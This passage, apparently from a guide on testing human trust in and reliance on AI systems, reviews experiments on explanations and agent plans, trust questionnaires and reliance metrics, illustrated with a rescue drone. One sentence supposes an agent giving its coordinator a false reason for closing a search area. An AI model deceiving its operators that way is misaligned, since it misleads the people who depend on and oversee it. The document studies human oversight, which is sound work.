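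*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments using pictures of meals and an AI that judged their fat content. Some participants predicted what the AI would decide, while others made the decision themselves with the AI's help. The AI's explanations either showed similar examples or stated a rule.

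Results on the prediction task did not predict results on the real decisions. People's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they performed either, even when they gave the ratings after making real decisions. This evidence covers only two kinds of explanation for one kind of question, but one clear mismatch is enough to show that testers cannot assume a prediction task is a valid substitute for real decisions.

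Some experiments that do use real decisions make it too easy for an explanation to look helpful. If the AI is much more accurate than the person, an explanation can raise the person's accuracy just by persuading them to agree more often, and the pair may still do worse than the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants, who judged whether reviews of beer and books were favourable and answered questions from a law-school admission test.

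People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but explanations did not add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, as in the invented flag figures above. A rescue team that tests only cases where the drone is right would mistake this greater acceptance for an improvement.

Despite both results, an explanation can help an operator catch an error if it contains something she can check. If the AI labels a picture of a sunlit boulder "red fabric, heat source", she can look for fabric and find none, but "94 per cent match" gives her nothing to look for. The experiments imply that a test needs cases in which the AI is wrong but its explanation sounds reasonable.

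### Agents that show their plan first

Agents built on language models offer a new kind of transparency, because many can write out a plan in plain language before they act. In principle, the user can then catch a mistake before it does harm. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people do this in an online experiment with 248 participants and an agent that carried out simulated everyday errands.

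The researchers chose six errands so that the agent's plan was sound for three and flawed for the other three. They formed four groups by varying participants' control over the plan and over its execution. Half of the participants could edit the plan, and the rest had to accept it. Half could approve, correct or override each action as the agent carried it out, and the rest received the result. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution.

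The group that could not change anything shows most clearly how people read a plan. The trust figures below are derived from the published calibration scores and the quality of each plan.

| Errand | Quality of plan (1–5) | Participants who trusted it | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
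| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Return flight | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86 per cent trusted a flawed plan and 87 per cent a sound one, so seeing the plan barely helped them tell the two apart. The study scores trust as calibrated if a person trusts a sound plan or distrusts a flawed one. This group averaged 0.51, compared with the 0.50 that someone would have scored by answering "yes" every time.

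The low score was partly due to a quirk of the software. The agent could carry out only one action per step, and the currency plan failed because it put two exchanges in one step. The plan looked sensible to a reader. The tutorial had explained the one-action rule, so the error was fair in the sense used earlier, but a newcomer could easily forget the rule.

The scoring is also open to question, because participants were asked about the outcome but marked on the plan. Those who trusted the credit card plan were marked wrong, though the agent paid the bill correctly in 78 per cent of runs. Those who trusted the plan for Japan were marked right, though the trip came out wrong 94 per cent of the time because the agent usually went on to pick an unsuitable itinerary. Participants still did badly when judged by outcomes, since their trust varied from 79 to 94 per cent while the agent's success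 varied from 0 to 98 per cent.

Seeing the actions and results was more informative. After the execution, the share of this group who trusted the failed currency exchanges fell from 89 to 52 per cent, so about half still believed the exchanges had succeeded. For the Japanese trip, at least 57 per cent trusted a wrong result. Anyone who compared the itinerary with the request could see the failure, because the request listed seven attractions, a limit on hotel prices and exact departure and return times.

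Giving people control helped on some errands and hurt on others. Among those who could edit the plan, 10 to 13 per cent got the currency exchanges right, compared with nobody in the other groups. Among those with a fixed plan, being able to step in during execution raised the success rate for Japan from 6 to 23 per cent. But editing also damaged good plans. The alarm errand succeeded in 89 to 95 per cent of cases when people left the plan alone and in only 75 to 82 per cent when they could edit it. Averaged over the six errands, the groups succeeded 47 to 56 per cent of the time, and neither kind of control had a significant overall benefit.

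Giving participants control did not improve calibration either. Editing the plan increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and stepping in during the execution increased effort. Of the 121 participants who could edit a plan, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could step in did so. They often intervened in the wrong places, so a count of interventions would have made their supervision look careful.

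All four groups dealt with a plan, so the experiment didn't test how people would have done without one. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old. A current agent would probably set the alarms and split the currency exchanges without trouble, so the error rates in the experiment don't show how often agents now in use make mistakes. People may remain willing to accept a plausible plan, and could well become more willing if the agent is right more often.

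In the rescue team's case, an agent might propose a plan to close the north gully, move the drone east and recall the second ground party. Each step sounds reasonable, but to check the plan the operator needs to know that the gully was covered only in sweep mode, and that information isn't in the plan. A display that put "covered in sweep mode only" beside the word "close" would let her compare that fact with the goal. The team could test this display against one that shows only the plan, using sound plans, obviously wrong plans and plans whose errors are apparent only with information from the flight log.

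### The case for familiarity over transparency

Showing people a system's reasoning helps unevenly, so perhaps operators should learn to work with systems they cannot see into. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues for this by comparing such systems to working dogs. A handler cannot inspect a dog's reasons, and the dog may act against orders. But after long training together, the handler can sense when the dog is reliable and when it is about to misbehave. Wood thinks people in charge of opaque AI, especially in war, should likewise train with it at length.

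Wood argues that trust doesn't require transparency, because people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. Extensive testing can show that an opaque system is capable and reliable. Regular users also pick up cues that they can't put into words, as when a tank commander senses that something is wrong with the vehicle. Wood concludes that familiarity is what matters, and that handlers should gain it long before the system goes into service. They should see the training data, watch the system make mistakes and try to trick or break it. After each deployment, they should help find out what went wrong.

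A rescue volunteer trained this way would have spent weeks hiding under spruces in a white jacket to see whether the drone found her. Even if she didn't know how its image classifier works, she would know not to trust its report that a forest is clear in March.

The experiments support part of the argument. People who could not see the apartment model's workings corrected its worst mistake better than people who could, so transparency was not necessary for catching it. The warning that restored the second group's performance contained information about the case they were judging but none about the model. In the agent experiment, people who could read every step of a plan sometimes still trusted it when it was wrong.

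Other results count against a strong version of Wood's view. Mercado's participants made better use of the agent's advice when they saw its reasoning, which suggests that reasons can help even people who have had some practice with a system. In the first two apartment experiments, all participants practised on ten ordinary cases with feedback, but this did not prepare them for a flat with three bathrooms. Wood could reply that ten cases are too few to build a relationship with a system, and that participants never tried to break the model during practice. That is reasonable, and it means the benefit would have to come from experience of failures. A volunteer who had watched months of smooth flights over open moor could be thoroughly familiar with the drone and still not know how it handles trees.

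Familiarity can also raise trust faster than it raises understanding. Wood says that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but concedes in a footnote that owners are not always as good at predicting what the animals will do. A tester would call this miscalibrated trust. In the agent experiment, participants who reported more experience with automatic assistants similarly had slightly worse-calibrated trust in the execution, with a correlation of −0.195. The link is weak and the experience was with other products, so the result barely weakens Wood's proposal, but it suggests that hours of use are a poor measure of a handler's skill.

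Wood lists several problems with comparing AI systems to dogs. AI systems don't fail from fear or excitement, so handlers have to learn different warning signs, and some causes of failure, such as corrupted training data, may give no warning. One fault can spread to many networked machines at once. Soldiers can also become too attached to robots, as when one ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one. Software updates create a further difficulty because they can suddenly change a system's weaknesses, which doesn't happen with a dog.

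Wood offers a conceptual argument and no trial of the method. He says that explanations might help a familiar handler to predict the system or might give false security, and that only empirical research can settle which. The rescue team could run a small version of that research by crossing two displays with two kinds of training:

| | Plain display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training flights | Group 1 | Group 2 |
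| Training on the drone's failures | Group 3 | Group 4 |

All four groups would train for the same number of hours and then search terrain they had not seen, with the same seeded errors. If Wood is right, group 3 should catch many more errors than group 1, and group 4 should do little better than group 3. If operators need to see reasons whatever their training, group 4 should do clearly better than group 3. The result might also depend on the terrain, because a sense of how the drone behaves in spruce forest may not help operators in snow.

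### Paid volunteers and trained operators

The participants in the apartment and agent experiments had signed up for short online jobs. Random assignment makes the comparison between displays fair for those people, but they are unlike an operator with two years' experience, and it is hard to say even in which direction an operator's results would differ.

A half-hour experiment is too short for people to learn to use a display well or to start ignoring it. Experienced operators know where to look, so a full display may not overload them. They might get more out of the uncertainty information than newcomers who have just learned what the symbols mean, or they might have stopped reading it after the first month.

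Errors are also much more common in these experiments than in most real work. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions in Mercado's study, and half the plans in the study by He and colleagues were flawed. Researchers need many errors to get enough data in a short time. But an operator whose drone has been right 300 times in a row approaches the next flag differently, and a 30-minute session can't give participants that history.

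The stakes were small as well. Participants in the agent experiment earned a bonus of 5 pence for each good plan and each correct result, up to 60 pence, and a failed currency exchange cost them nothing beyond the missed bonus. Those in the apartment experiments received a flat fee. Some people presumably read less carefully than they would if their own money or a walker's life were at risk. Higher stakes can also cause stress and haste, which might make a crowded display even harder to use.

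A mountain rescue team will never have 91 trained operators for each display. It can use online volunteers to compare several designs cheaply and discard those that lead people to accept obvious errors. Its own dozen operators can then alternate between the two best displays over a season of training flights, with a few deliberate errors spread across the flights. A test with twelve people will detect only large differences, but they are the people who fly the drone, and by the end of the season they will be used to the displays.

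## Questionnaires that measure trust and perceived transparency

Over that season, the rescue team will also want to know how much its operators trust the drone. Seeded errors and probes don't measure this, so testers ask the operators. The quickest way is to use a single question, such as "How much do you trust the drone, from 1 to 7?" But one operator may answer 5 because the flags are usually right, and another because she thinks the manufacturer is honest. Researchers often combine several statements, called items, into a scale and add up or average the answers.

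### How researchers build and check a scale

The most widely used trust scale consists of 12 statements developed from a list of words. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, took words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether each word was related to trust and suggested others, which produced a list of 96. Next, 120 people at a university rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. In a third experiment, participants rated how similar pairs of words from a smaller set were. The researchers used these ratings to group the words into clusters, and wrote the 12 statements from the clusters.

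After writing the items, researchers have many people answer them about a system to see which answers rise and fall together. Suppose operators who agree that a drone performs consistently also tend to agree that it helps them, while those who say they know its limits also tend to say they know what it can do. If the two pairs of answers are only loosely related to each other, the scale probably measures two things. Factor analysis is the statistical method that finds such groups, called factors. It gives each item a loading on each factor, which shows how closely the item is related to that factor. Researchers usually explore the grouping in one set of people, then use a confirmatory analysis to check whether it also fits the answers of another set.

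Items that measure the same thing should agree with one another. The usual measure of this internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha, which for items with a similar spread of answers is about

α = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*],

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of them. Four items with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 0.80. Twelve such items have an alpha of 0.92, although no item agrees with the others any better than before, so long scales look good partly because they are long. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, want an alpha above 0.7 for an experimental scale and above 0.8 for an established one. They treat values over 0.95, or even over 0.9, as a sign that the items repeat each other. They also recommend another measure, McDonald's omega, because alpha assumes that every item reflects the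 factor equally well, which is seldom true.

A consistent scale can still measure the wrong thing. Answers to twelve items about how pleasant a drone is to fly might correlate perfectly with each other and have little to do with trust. To check validity, researchers test whether scores are higher for a system that deserves more trust, and whether scores correlate with related measures, such as a general tendency to trust machines. They also test whether scores predict what people will do or, more often, what people say they would do.

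### The main scales

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published their trust scale in 2000. People rate each of its 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and the rest express trust or familiarity, such as "The system is dependable". The tester reverses each distrust answer by subtracting it from 8 and then averages all 12 answers.

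Participants in the original experiments rated words rather than machines. According to the scale's entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires about human-robot interaction kept at George Mason University, the paper doesn't report how the words were turned into statements, and the statements may never have been tested in the original work. Other researchers have since tested them. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath and colleagues, 2025) reports four online studies in the United States, with 270, 270, 182 and 180 participants.

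In the first study, each participant read a short description of an AI that drove a car, helped choose a phone plan or diagnosed illness. Half read that it performed well and half that it performed badly. The second study instead varied the system's integrity (whether it acted fairly and in line with the user's goals) and replaced the medical app with one that booked flights. In both studies and for every application, trust scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better system. The trust score was also the best predictor of whether people said they would use the system. Their general trust in other people mostly made no difference, although many theories of trust in automation include a general tendency to trust without specifying whether it concerns people or machines.

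Twelve items are too many to answer after every flight, so McGrath and colleagues kept the three that best represented the whole scale and best predicted intentions. Users rate how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they feel able to trust it. In the last two studies, participants read about a virtual assistant and answered either the full scale or the short form. The short form detected differences in the assistant's performance and integrity, even though none of its items mentions integrity, and it predicted intentions about as well as the full scale.

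These results are useful, but the participants only read about the systems. Someone who has just read that an assistant performs badly will say she doesn't trust it. The short form is meant for repeated use, yet nobody in the studies answered it more than once. Its alpha was 0.97, which for three items implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between them. By Razin and Feigh's standard, the team would be asking nearly the same question three times. That may be acceptable in a quick check, but the team couldn't tell from the answers why trust had changed.

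The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American non-profit organisation that does research for the government. Four of its nine items concern the operator's understanding of the system and five concern its performance, all rated from 1 to 7. Wojton, Porter and colleagues published it in 2020 and tested it on separate military-affiliated and civilian samples. They found the same two factors in both, and scores on the factors predicted scores on related measures. The Institute has recommended TOAST for any user of any system, including for predicting misuse and disuse, but it found no correlation between the scores and reliance in its own experiment.

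Körber's scale is longer and broader. Körber defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system's actions, whether or not the user can monitor it or step in. The entry *Trust in Automation (TiA)* in the HRI Scale Database lists 19 items. Some are about the system being tested ("The system works reliably"), while others are about its developers, the user's experience of similar systems, and automation in general ("Automated systems generally work well"). The broader items help testers separate an operator's opinion of a particular drone from her opinion of automation in general. If she rates automation highly but has little trust in the drone, the cause is probably something about the drone.

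General scales are less suited to questions about a particular moment. Holthausen (2020) built a scale for such questions in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*. In the first of two studies, participants who watched a video of an automated car nearly failing gave different scores from those who watched an uneventful drive, and the results showed that trust in a situation could be separated from general trust in automation. In the second, people drove a simulator on one route with automated lane keeping only and on another with adaptive cruise control as well. The rescue team can't simply replace "car" with "drone" in the items, but it can similarly ask about the flight that has just ended.

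### Two operators with the same total

Suppose two of the team's operators, Ana and Ben, fill in TOAST after a month with the drone.

| Item | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| I understand what the system should do | 7 | 4 |
| I understand the system's limitations | 6 | 1 |
| I understand the system's capabilities | 6 | 3 |
| I understand how the system executes tasks | 7 | 2 |
| **Understanding, out of 28** | **26** | **10** |
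| The system helps me achieve my goals | 3 | 7 |
| The system performs consistently | 3 | 7 |
| The system performs the way it should | 3 | 6 |
| I feel comfortable relying on the information it provides | 2 | 7 |
| I am rarely surprised by how the system responds | 6 | 6 |
| **Performance, out of 35** | **17** | **33** |
| **Total, out of 63** | **43** | **43** |

Ana says she understands the drone and thinks it performs poorly. The tester should compare her opinion with the drone's record over the type of terrain she searches. If she mostly flies over woodland, where only 30 of every 100 flags show a real person, she is right, and the team should restrict the drone to open ground until the engineers improve it. If she mostly flies over moor, where 90 of every 100 flags are real, she underrates it, and the tester should show her the record and check whether she has been rejecting good flags.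 More lessons on how the drone works are unlikely to help, unless a knowledge test shows that she understands less than she thinks.

Ben rates the drone very highly and admits he doesn't know its limits. Before he flies alone, the tester should give him a knowledge test and some seeded errors under trees, and he will probably need training on the drone's failures. If the training works, his understanding score might rise from 10 to 22 and his performance score might fall from 33 to 21. His total would still be 43 although he would be a much safer operator, so the team should report the two parts separately.

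The last item can be misleading. Ana is rarely surprised because she expects the drone to go wrong, yet this adds six points to her rating of its performance.

### Faults in the scales

Jian's scale may make people look more trusting than they are. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that its scores are skewed towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered, so the bias may have affected many published results.

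The wording of the items could cause this. An operator with no strong opinion of the drone might answer 4 to nearly everything, but 1 to "deceptive" and "underhanded", because a drone can hardly be either. Reverse-scoring turns each 1 into a 7, which raises his average from 4 to 4.5. The order may also matter, since the negative items come first, and an operator who has just rejected several of them may then rate the drone more favourably. Testers can randomise the order, or give half the operators the trust items first and compare the two groups' scores. A constant upward bias does little harm when a team compares two displays, but it invalidates a rule such as "operators must score at least 5".

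Researchers disagree about whether the scale measures one thing or two. In the original word ratings, trust and distrust had correlations of about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues treated them as opposites. But *To trust or distrust AI* (2025), an experiment in which 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, found that the answers formed separate trust and distrust factors, and argues that the two are different. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but they caution that the wording may have produced them, because people can respond differently to negative statements whatever the subject. Razin and Feigh similarly warn about factors that merely separate positive from negative items.

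In the first study by McGrath and colleagues, the item "I am wary of the system" loaded at 0.40 and 0.48 on the two factors, so it did not clearly belong to either. That makes sense for the drone, since a good operator can trust it over moor and still be wary of it. Until researchers settle the question, testers can report the distrust items separately as well as in the total.

Researchers also change scales but still rely on the validation evidence for the originals. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of how people have used Jian's scale, warns that altering the components of a validated survey can easily undermine it. A rescue team might drop "The system has integrity" because it sounds odd, replace "system" with "drone" and use five answer points instead of seven. The team could not then compare a 4 out of 5 on the remaining eleven items with published scores.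 If the team has to change the scale, it should recheck the internal consistency and include at least one comparison in which trust ought to differ, such as between flights over moor and flights under trees.

Researchers have tested some scales more thoroughly than others, as ratings in the HRI Scale Database show. The database's experts check whether the paper behind a scale meets 13 guidelines, such as defining the construct (the thing to be measured) and reporting a test of validity. A ten-item scale for trust between people and industrial robots meets 85 per cent of the guidelines, Körber's scale meets 62 per cent and Jian's meets 46 per cent. Körber's scale lost points partly because Körber added two items after the analysis. The database does not yet rate TOAST or Holthausen's scale.

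Each rating applies to a single paper, so a low one doesn't mean that the scale works badly. The System Usability Scale gets 23 per cent and the NASA workload index 38, and according to the database's guidance, a scale without a perfect score may still be worth using. For the same reason, the studies by McGrath and colleagues do not raise the 46 per cent for Jian's original paper. A team choosing a scale can use the rating to find out which tests a paper lacks, then look for later studies that include them.

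The questionnaires also overlap a great deal. Razin and Feigh found 62 trust questionnaires in 173 experimental papers. Twelve of these accounted for about half of the use, while a third of the papers had created their own questions, often borrowing from existing scales. Of the 62 questionnaires, 24 per cent came with no analysis of reliability or validity, and another 24 per cent with only Cronbach's alpha. Razin and Feigh compared the questionnaires with better evidence and grouped their many differently named factors into ten. They take this as a sign that researchers are converging on a common account of trust.

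Some of that convergence may be due to borrowing, because scales that share questions tend to produce the same factors. If the team uses both Jian's scale and the short form, the scores will agree closely because all three short items come from the longer scale, so the agreement is not extra evidence that operators trust the drone.

Two scales with "trust" in the name can also measure different things. Razin and Feigh note that some researchers count a user's understanding as part of trust, while others count it as one of trust's causes. If understanding is a cause, 26 of Ana's 43 points measure something other than trust.

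### Asking about transparency

Some trust scales contain items about transparency. Körber's includes "The system state was always clear to me" and "I was able to understand why things happened". The second version of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust treats "transparent" as one of five dimensions of trust. A team that wants to know whether a clearer display increases trust should score such items separately. Otherwise the display could raise the trust score by making operators feel better informed, even if they don't trust the drone any more than before.

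These answers measure perceived transparency, which is how clear the system seems to the operator. They do not measure how much the system shows or how much the operator has understood. An operator who never noticed the word SWEEP may give 7 to "The system state was always clear to me", because she doesn't know she missed anything. A colleague who saw the word and wondered why the mode had changed may give 4, despite being better informed.

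For the same reason, adding a signal can lower the ratings. Suppose the new display shades the ground where the pictures may miss a person. Operators who were happy with the old map may ask why so much of the new one is grey. The signal inventory would show that the new display reveals more, and probes would show whether operators understood it. The lower rating would still be useful, because designers would learn from it that people find the shading confusing or alarming.

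Interviews help explain a rating. Good questions include "When were you unsure what the drone was doing?" and "What did you want to know that the screen didn't show?" "Was the mode display clear?" is less useful because it reveals which part of the screen the team cares about and invites a polite yes. To learn about trust, the interviewer can ask "What would you let the drone do without checking?" The reply might be "Count sheep on the moor, but not clear a forest", which is more specific than a score. It helps if the interviewer didn't design the display, since volunteers may not want to criticise it to the designer's face. Two people should then sort the replies into themes separately and compare their results, so the findings don't depend on one person's interpretation.

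In a debrief after a flight, the tester can replay the recording and stop at each decision the drone made. The operator explains what she thought it was doing, and what on the screen made her think so, before the tester shows her the log. If she has already learned that the walker was under a spruce, she may sincerely but wrongly remember doubting the drone. She should fill in the questionnaires before the debrief, because an hour of discussing the drone's mistakes will probably change her ratings.

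### When to ask

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) points out that most studies measure trust only once, at the end. In its experiment, 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen before. In each of 40 trials, they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and rated their trust. The changes in their ratings were influenced by a contrast effect, in which people's opinion of one thing depends on what they compare it with, here presumably their own answer. They were also influenced by outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out. For example, if the drone misses a walker but a ground party happens to find him, operators may lose less trust in the drone than if he had died.

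A rating before first use records what operators expect. Without it, the team can't tell whether Ben's high opinion comes from his month of flying or from the sales brochure. The team can also ask about trust in machines generally, before experience with the drone influences the answer.

*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) shows how much a final rating can leave out. In the study, 294 people recruited online sorted pictures of bullet cartridges and empty casings. They could let an automated assistant called Helper do the sorting, and it was correct either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. Participants filled in TOAST before training, after deciding case by case whether to use Helper, and again after deciding for blocks of four cases at once, with a different penalty for errors in each block.

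After the case-by-case phase, trust had fallen among people with the 60 per cent Helper but had not changed significantly among those with the 90 per cent one. After the blocks it fell in both groups, although neither Helper had become less accurate. With only the last questionnaire, the researchers would not have known that trust in the better Helper did not fall significantly until the task changed. They can't say whether the penalties or the loss of control over single cases caused this later fall, because both changed at once. They propose further phases to separate the two. Another limitation is that 120 of the 419 people who started the experiment quit.

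Ratings on the understanding items fell along with the others, even though participants had gained experience with Helper. They may have discovered that they understood it less well than they had thought, or its errors may have lowered their opinion of everything about it. A fall in this score therefore doesn't by itself show that a display has become less clear.

Operators have time for only one or two questions after a single event, such as a mode change or a disputed flag. A full scale would interrupt the search, and thinking about trust every few minutes might itself make operators more cautious. Razin and Feigh, citing Körber, say the great weakness of very short measures is that their scores vary a lot from one occasion to the next. Testers should average these ratings over many events rather than draw conclusions from any one of them.

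After a failure, the tester should ask operators to rate their trust both before and after they learn the cause. Suppose Ana's rating falls from 5 to 2 when the drone misses a volunteer hidden under a tree, then rises to 4 when she hears that the drone was in sweep mode. The explanation has restored most of her trust, and the tester should check that it has done so for the right flights. It helps to ask about each function separately. If her trust in the route planning also collapsed, she has generalised from an unrelated failure.

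To track trust over several weeks, the team needs to use the same items in the same order and record which software version each operator was using. It also needs to know how large a change must be before it is unlikely to be chance. Suppose scores on a scale have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a reliability of 0.94. The typical error in one score is 1.2 × √(1 − 0.94), or about 0.29. The difference between two scores has a typical error of about 0.42, so a change of less than 0.8 in one operator's score could easily be chance. If 0.94 is a Cronbach's alpha, the real margin is wider, because alpha does not account for day-to-day variation in a person's answers. Changes in the average of a dozen operators are more dependable, but they can hide two people whose trust has moved in opposite directions.

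Whatever the timing, a single overall rating combines conditions that testers need to separate. An operator who would rate her trust at 6 over moor and 2 under trees may give 4 overall, and so may a colleague who would give 4 for both. The form doesn't show that she knows where the drone works well and he apparently doesn't. The team should ask about each kind of ground separately, after flights on which something depended on the drone. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a survey of experimental methods, found that experiments often don't include all three elements that theory requires, which are vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude. An operator who watches a demonstration in the car park risks nothing, so her rating shows what she thinks of the drone's abilities, not whether she would rely on it in a search.

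### Using automation scales for language models

Testers of chatbots and AI agents often want to use these scales too, with good reason. Questions about reliability and confidence make sense for almost any tool. McGrath and colleagues found that Jian's scale responded in much the same way for a car, a medical app and an assistant that recommended phone plans. An established scale also lets researchers compare results for new systems with more than twenty years of earlier results, which they could not do if every kind of AI had its own questionnaire.

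The case against using automation scales for language models rests on how these models differ from earlier automation. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, a preprint presenting a scale for language models, argues that their text can simulate expertise, credibility and empathy, which makes it harder to distinguish informing people from persuading them. Scales made for automation have no items about whether users feel persuaded or mistake fluent writing for knowledge. Users may also be unsure what "the system" refers to, since the same chatbot can be excellent at summarising a report and poor at counting the people mentioned in it. McGrath and colleagues offer little evidence on this point, because their participants read a description of an assistant and never talked to one.

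The meaning of some items depends on the system being rated. "The system is deceptive" is a sensible item for an agent that has given a false reason for closing the north gully, but it is a strange one for a drone, and the strangeness probably inflates the drone's score. A score of 5 may therefore represent different amounts of trust for the drone and the agent, even if the questionnaire is worded identically.

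It is reasonable for most teams to use an automation scale to compare versions of the same assistant, but not to compare it with other machines. They should add questions about particular tasks. The rescue team could ask its coordinator how much she trusts the agent to write up the radio log, move the drone, and close a search area without asking her. The team should also ask whether she checked the agent's last summary against the flight log, since she may trust the summary only because it reads well.

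## What operators do: measuring reliance and comparing it with stated trust

Two coordinators may both rate their trust in the agent at 5 out of 7, while one closes every area it proposes and the other checks each proposal against the flight log and turns down a third of them. To see this difference, testers have to record what people do with a system's advice in cases where the testers know whether the advice is right. In the clearest design, an operator judges each case alone, then sees the AI's answer and can change her mind.

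### One hundred images

Suppose an operator decides whether each of 100 drone images shows a person, sees the drone's answer, and then gives her final answer. When the first two answers match, she keeps hers.

| First answers | Images | What she does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Only the drone right | 20 | Switches in 14 | 14 |
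| Only the operator right | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | | 78 |

The operator scores 70 on her own, and the drone scores 80. Together they score 78, so the drone has helped her, but she would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's. Hers is 90 per cent, but this overstates her dependence on the drone, because on 70 of those 90 images they agreed from the start. She switched to the drone's answer on the other 20, rightly on 14 and wrongly on 6.

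The switching rate leaves out the images on which they agreed from the start:

switching rate = answers changed to match the AI / first answers that differed from the AI's

She switched on 20 of 30 images, or 67 per cent. This is a better measure of the drone's influence, but it doesn't show whether she switched on the right images.

Many researchers instead count how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. The operator accepted 74 of the drone's 80 correct answers (92.5 per cent) and rejected only 4 of its 20 wrong ones (20 per cent). Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that such figures don't separate advice that changed a person's answer from advice that matched it. The operator ended up with 16 of the drone's wrong answers, but she had made 10 of those mistakes herself before she saw the drone's answer.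 In the other six cases, which are more worrying, she gave up a correct answer for the drone's wrong one.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only the cases in which one party was right and the other wrong. They use two rates:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected by following the AI / wrong first answers on which the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept against the AI / right first answers on which the AI was wrong

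The operator is fairly good at taking correct advice (14/20, or 0.70) and poor at resisting wrong advice (4/10, or 0.40). But the second rate is based on only ten of the test's 100 images, and her true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.69. Testers who want a precise figure for resisting wrong advice need many more cases in which the operator is right and the AI is wrong.

The two rates also explain why the team scores less than the drone. By holding firm, she saves 0.40 × 10 = 4 images that the drone got wrong. By refusing correct advice, she loses 0.30 × 20 = 6 that it got right. The team beats the AI only if

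RSR × (cases only the operator had right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases only the AI had right).

Here 4 is less than 6, so the team falls two short. When the operator is better than the AI system, the team also has to beat her, which requires the same comparison with the roles reversed.

The same habits can produce a better team score on another set of images. Suppose the operator and the drone are never both wrong, and each is the only one right on 20 images. With the same rates of 0.70 and 0.40, the operator gains 8 images and loses 6, so the team scores 82, compared with 80 for either alone. The rates describe how the operator treats advice, but the team's score also depends on how much her mistakes overlap with the drone's.

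### What the two rates showed in experiments

Schemmer and colleagues tested their rates on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each person judged 16 reviews, answering once before seeing the AI's verdict on a review and again afterwards. For half of the people, the words that had influenced the AI were also highlighted. The AI was normally 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time.

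Highlighting raised RAIR from 30 to 39 per cent, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR changed little, from 72 to 69 per cent. People in both groups took little of the correct advice, and neither group did significantly better with the AI than alone. A plain agreement rate would have risen with the highlighting, but it would not have shown whether people were choosing better which advice to accept or just accepting more of it.

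Other explanations have shifted both rates. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that list influential features with explanations that show similar examples. People who saw examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only features, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. The estimates are very imprecise, with intervals running from about 1 to 25 per cent for the drop in RSR and from almost nothing to 33 per cent for the rise in RAIR. Still, a designer who looked only at RAIR would have chosen the examples and missed the drop in RSR.

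Researchers have not settled on one way to score reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) identifies three main approaches and reports little research on whether they are valid across different fields. Switching from a wrong initial answer to the AI's right one is called "correct AI reliance" in one approach and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. A team comparing its results with published ones should therefore check the formulas rather than rely on the labels.

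Asking for a first answer also changes the task. People may be reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this kept their participants' RAIR low. In a real search, nobody judges every image twice. Researchers can instead use the unaided answers of similar people to predict what an operator would have said alone. If four in five operators miss a person in a white jacket when they work without the drone, another operator who finds him with its help probably would have missed him without it. This is only an estimate, but it doesn't change how operators normally work.

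### Estimates and alarms

For advice that is a number, testers can measure how far a person moves towards it. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose an operator thinks the walker has gone 2 kilometres from the car park. The agent's estimate is 5 kilometres, and she settles on 3.5. She moved 1.5 of the 3 kilometres between her first estimate and the agent's, so the weight she gave the advice is 1.5/3, or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it.

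An average of 0.5 across a group may mean that everyone moved halfway towards the advice, or that half adopted it and half ignored it, so testers should also look at the spread of weights. The measure is also unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If an operator's first estimate is 4.9, the agent's advice is 5 and she then revises her estimate to 4.7, the weight is −2. If her first estimate is 5, the weight is undefined.

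The right weight depends on who is more accurate. If neither party tends to guess too high or too low and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the advice is

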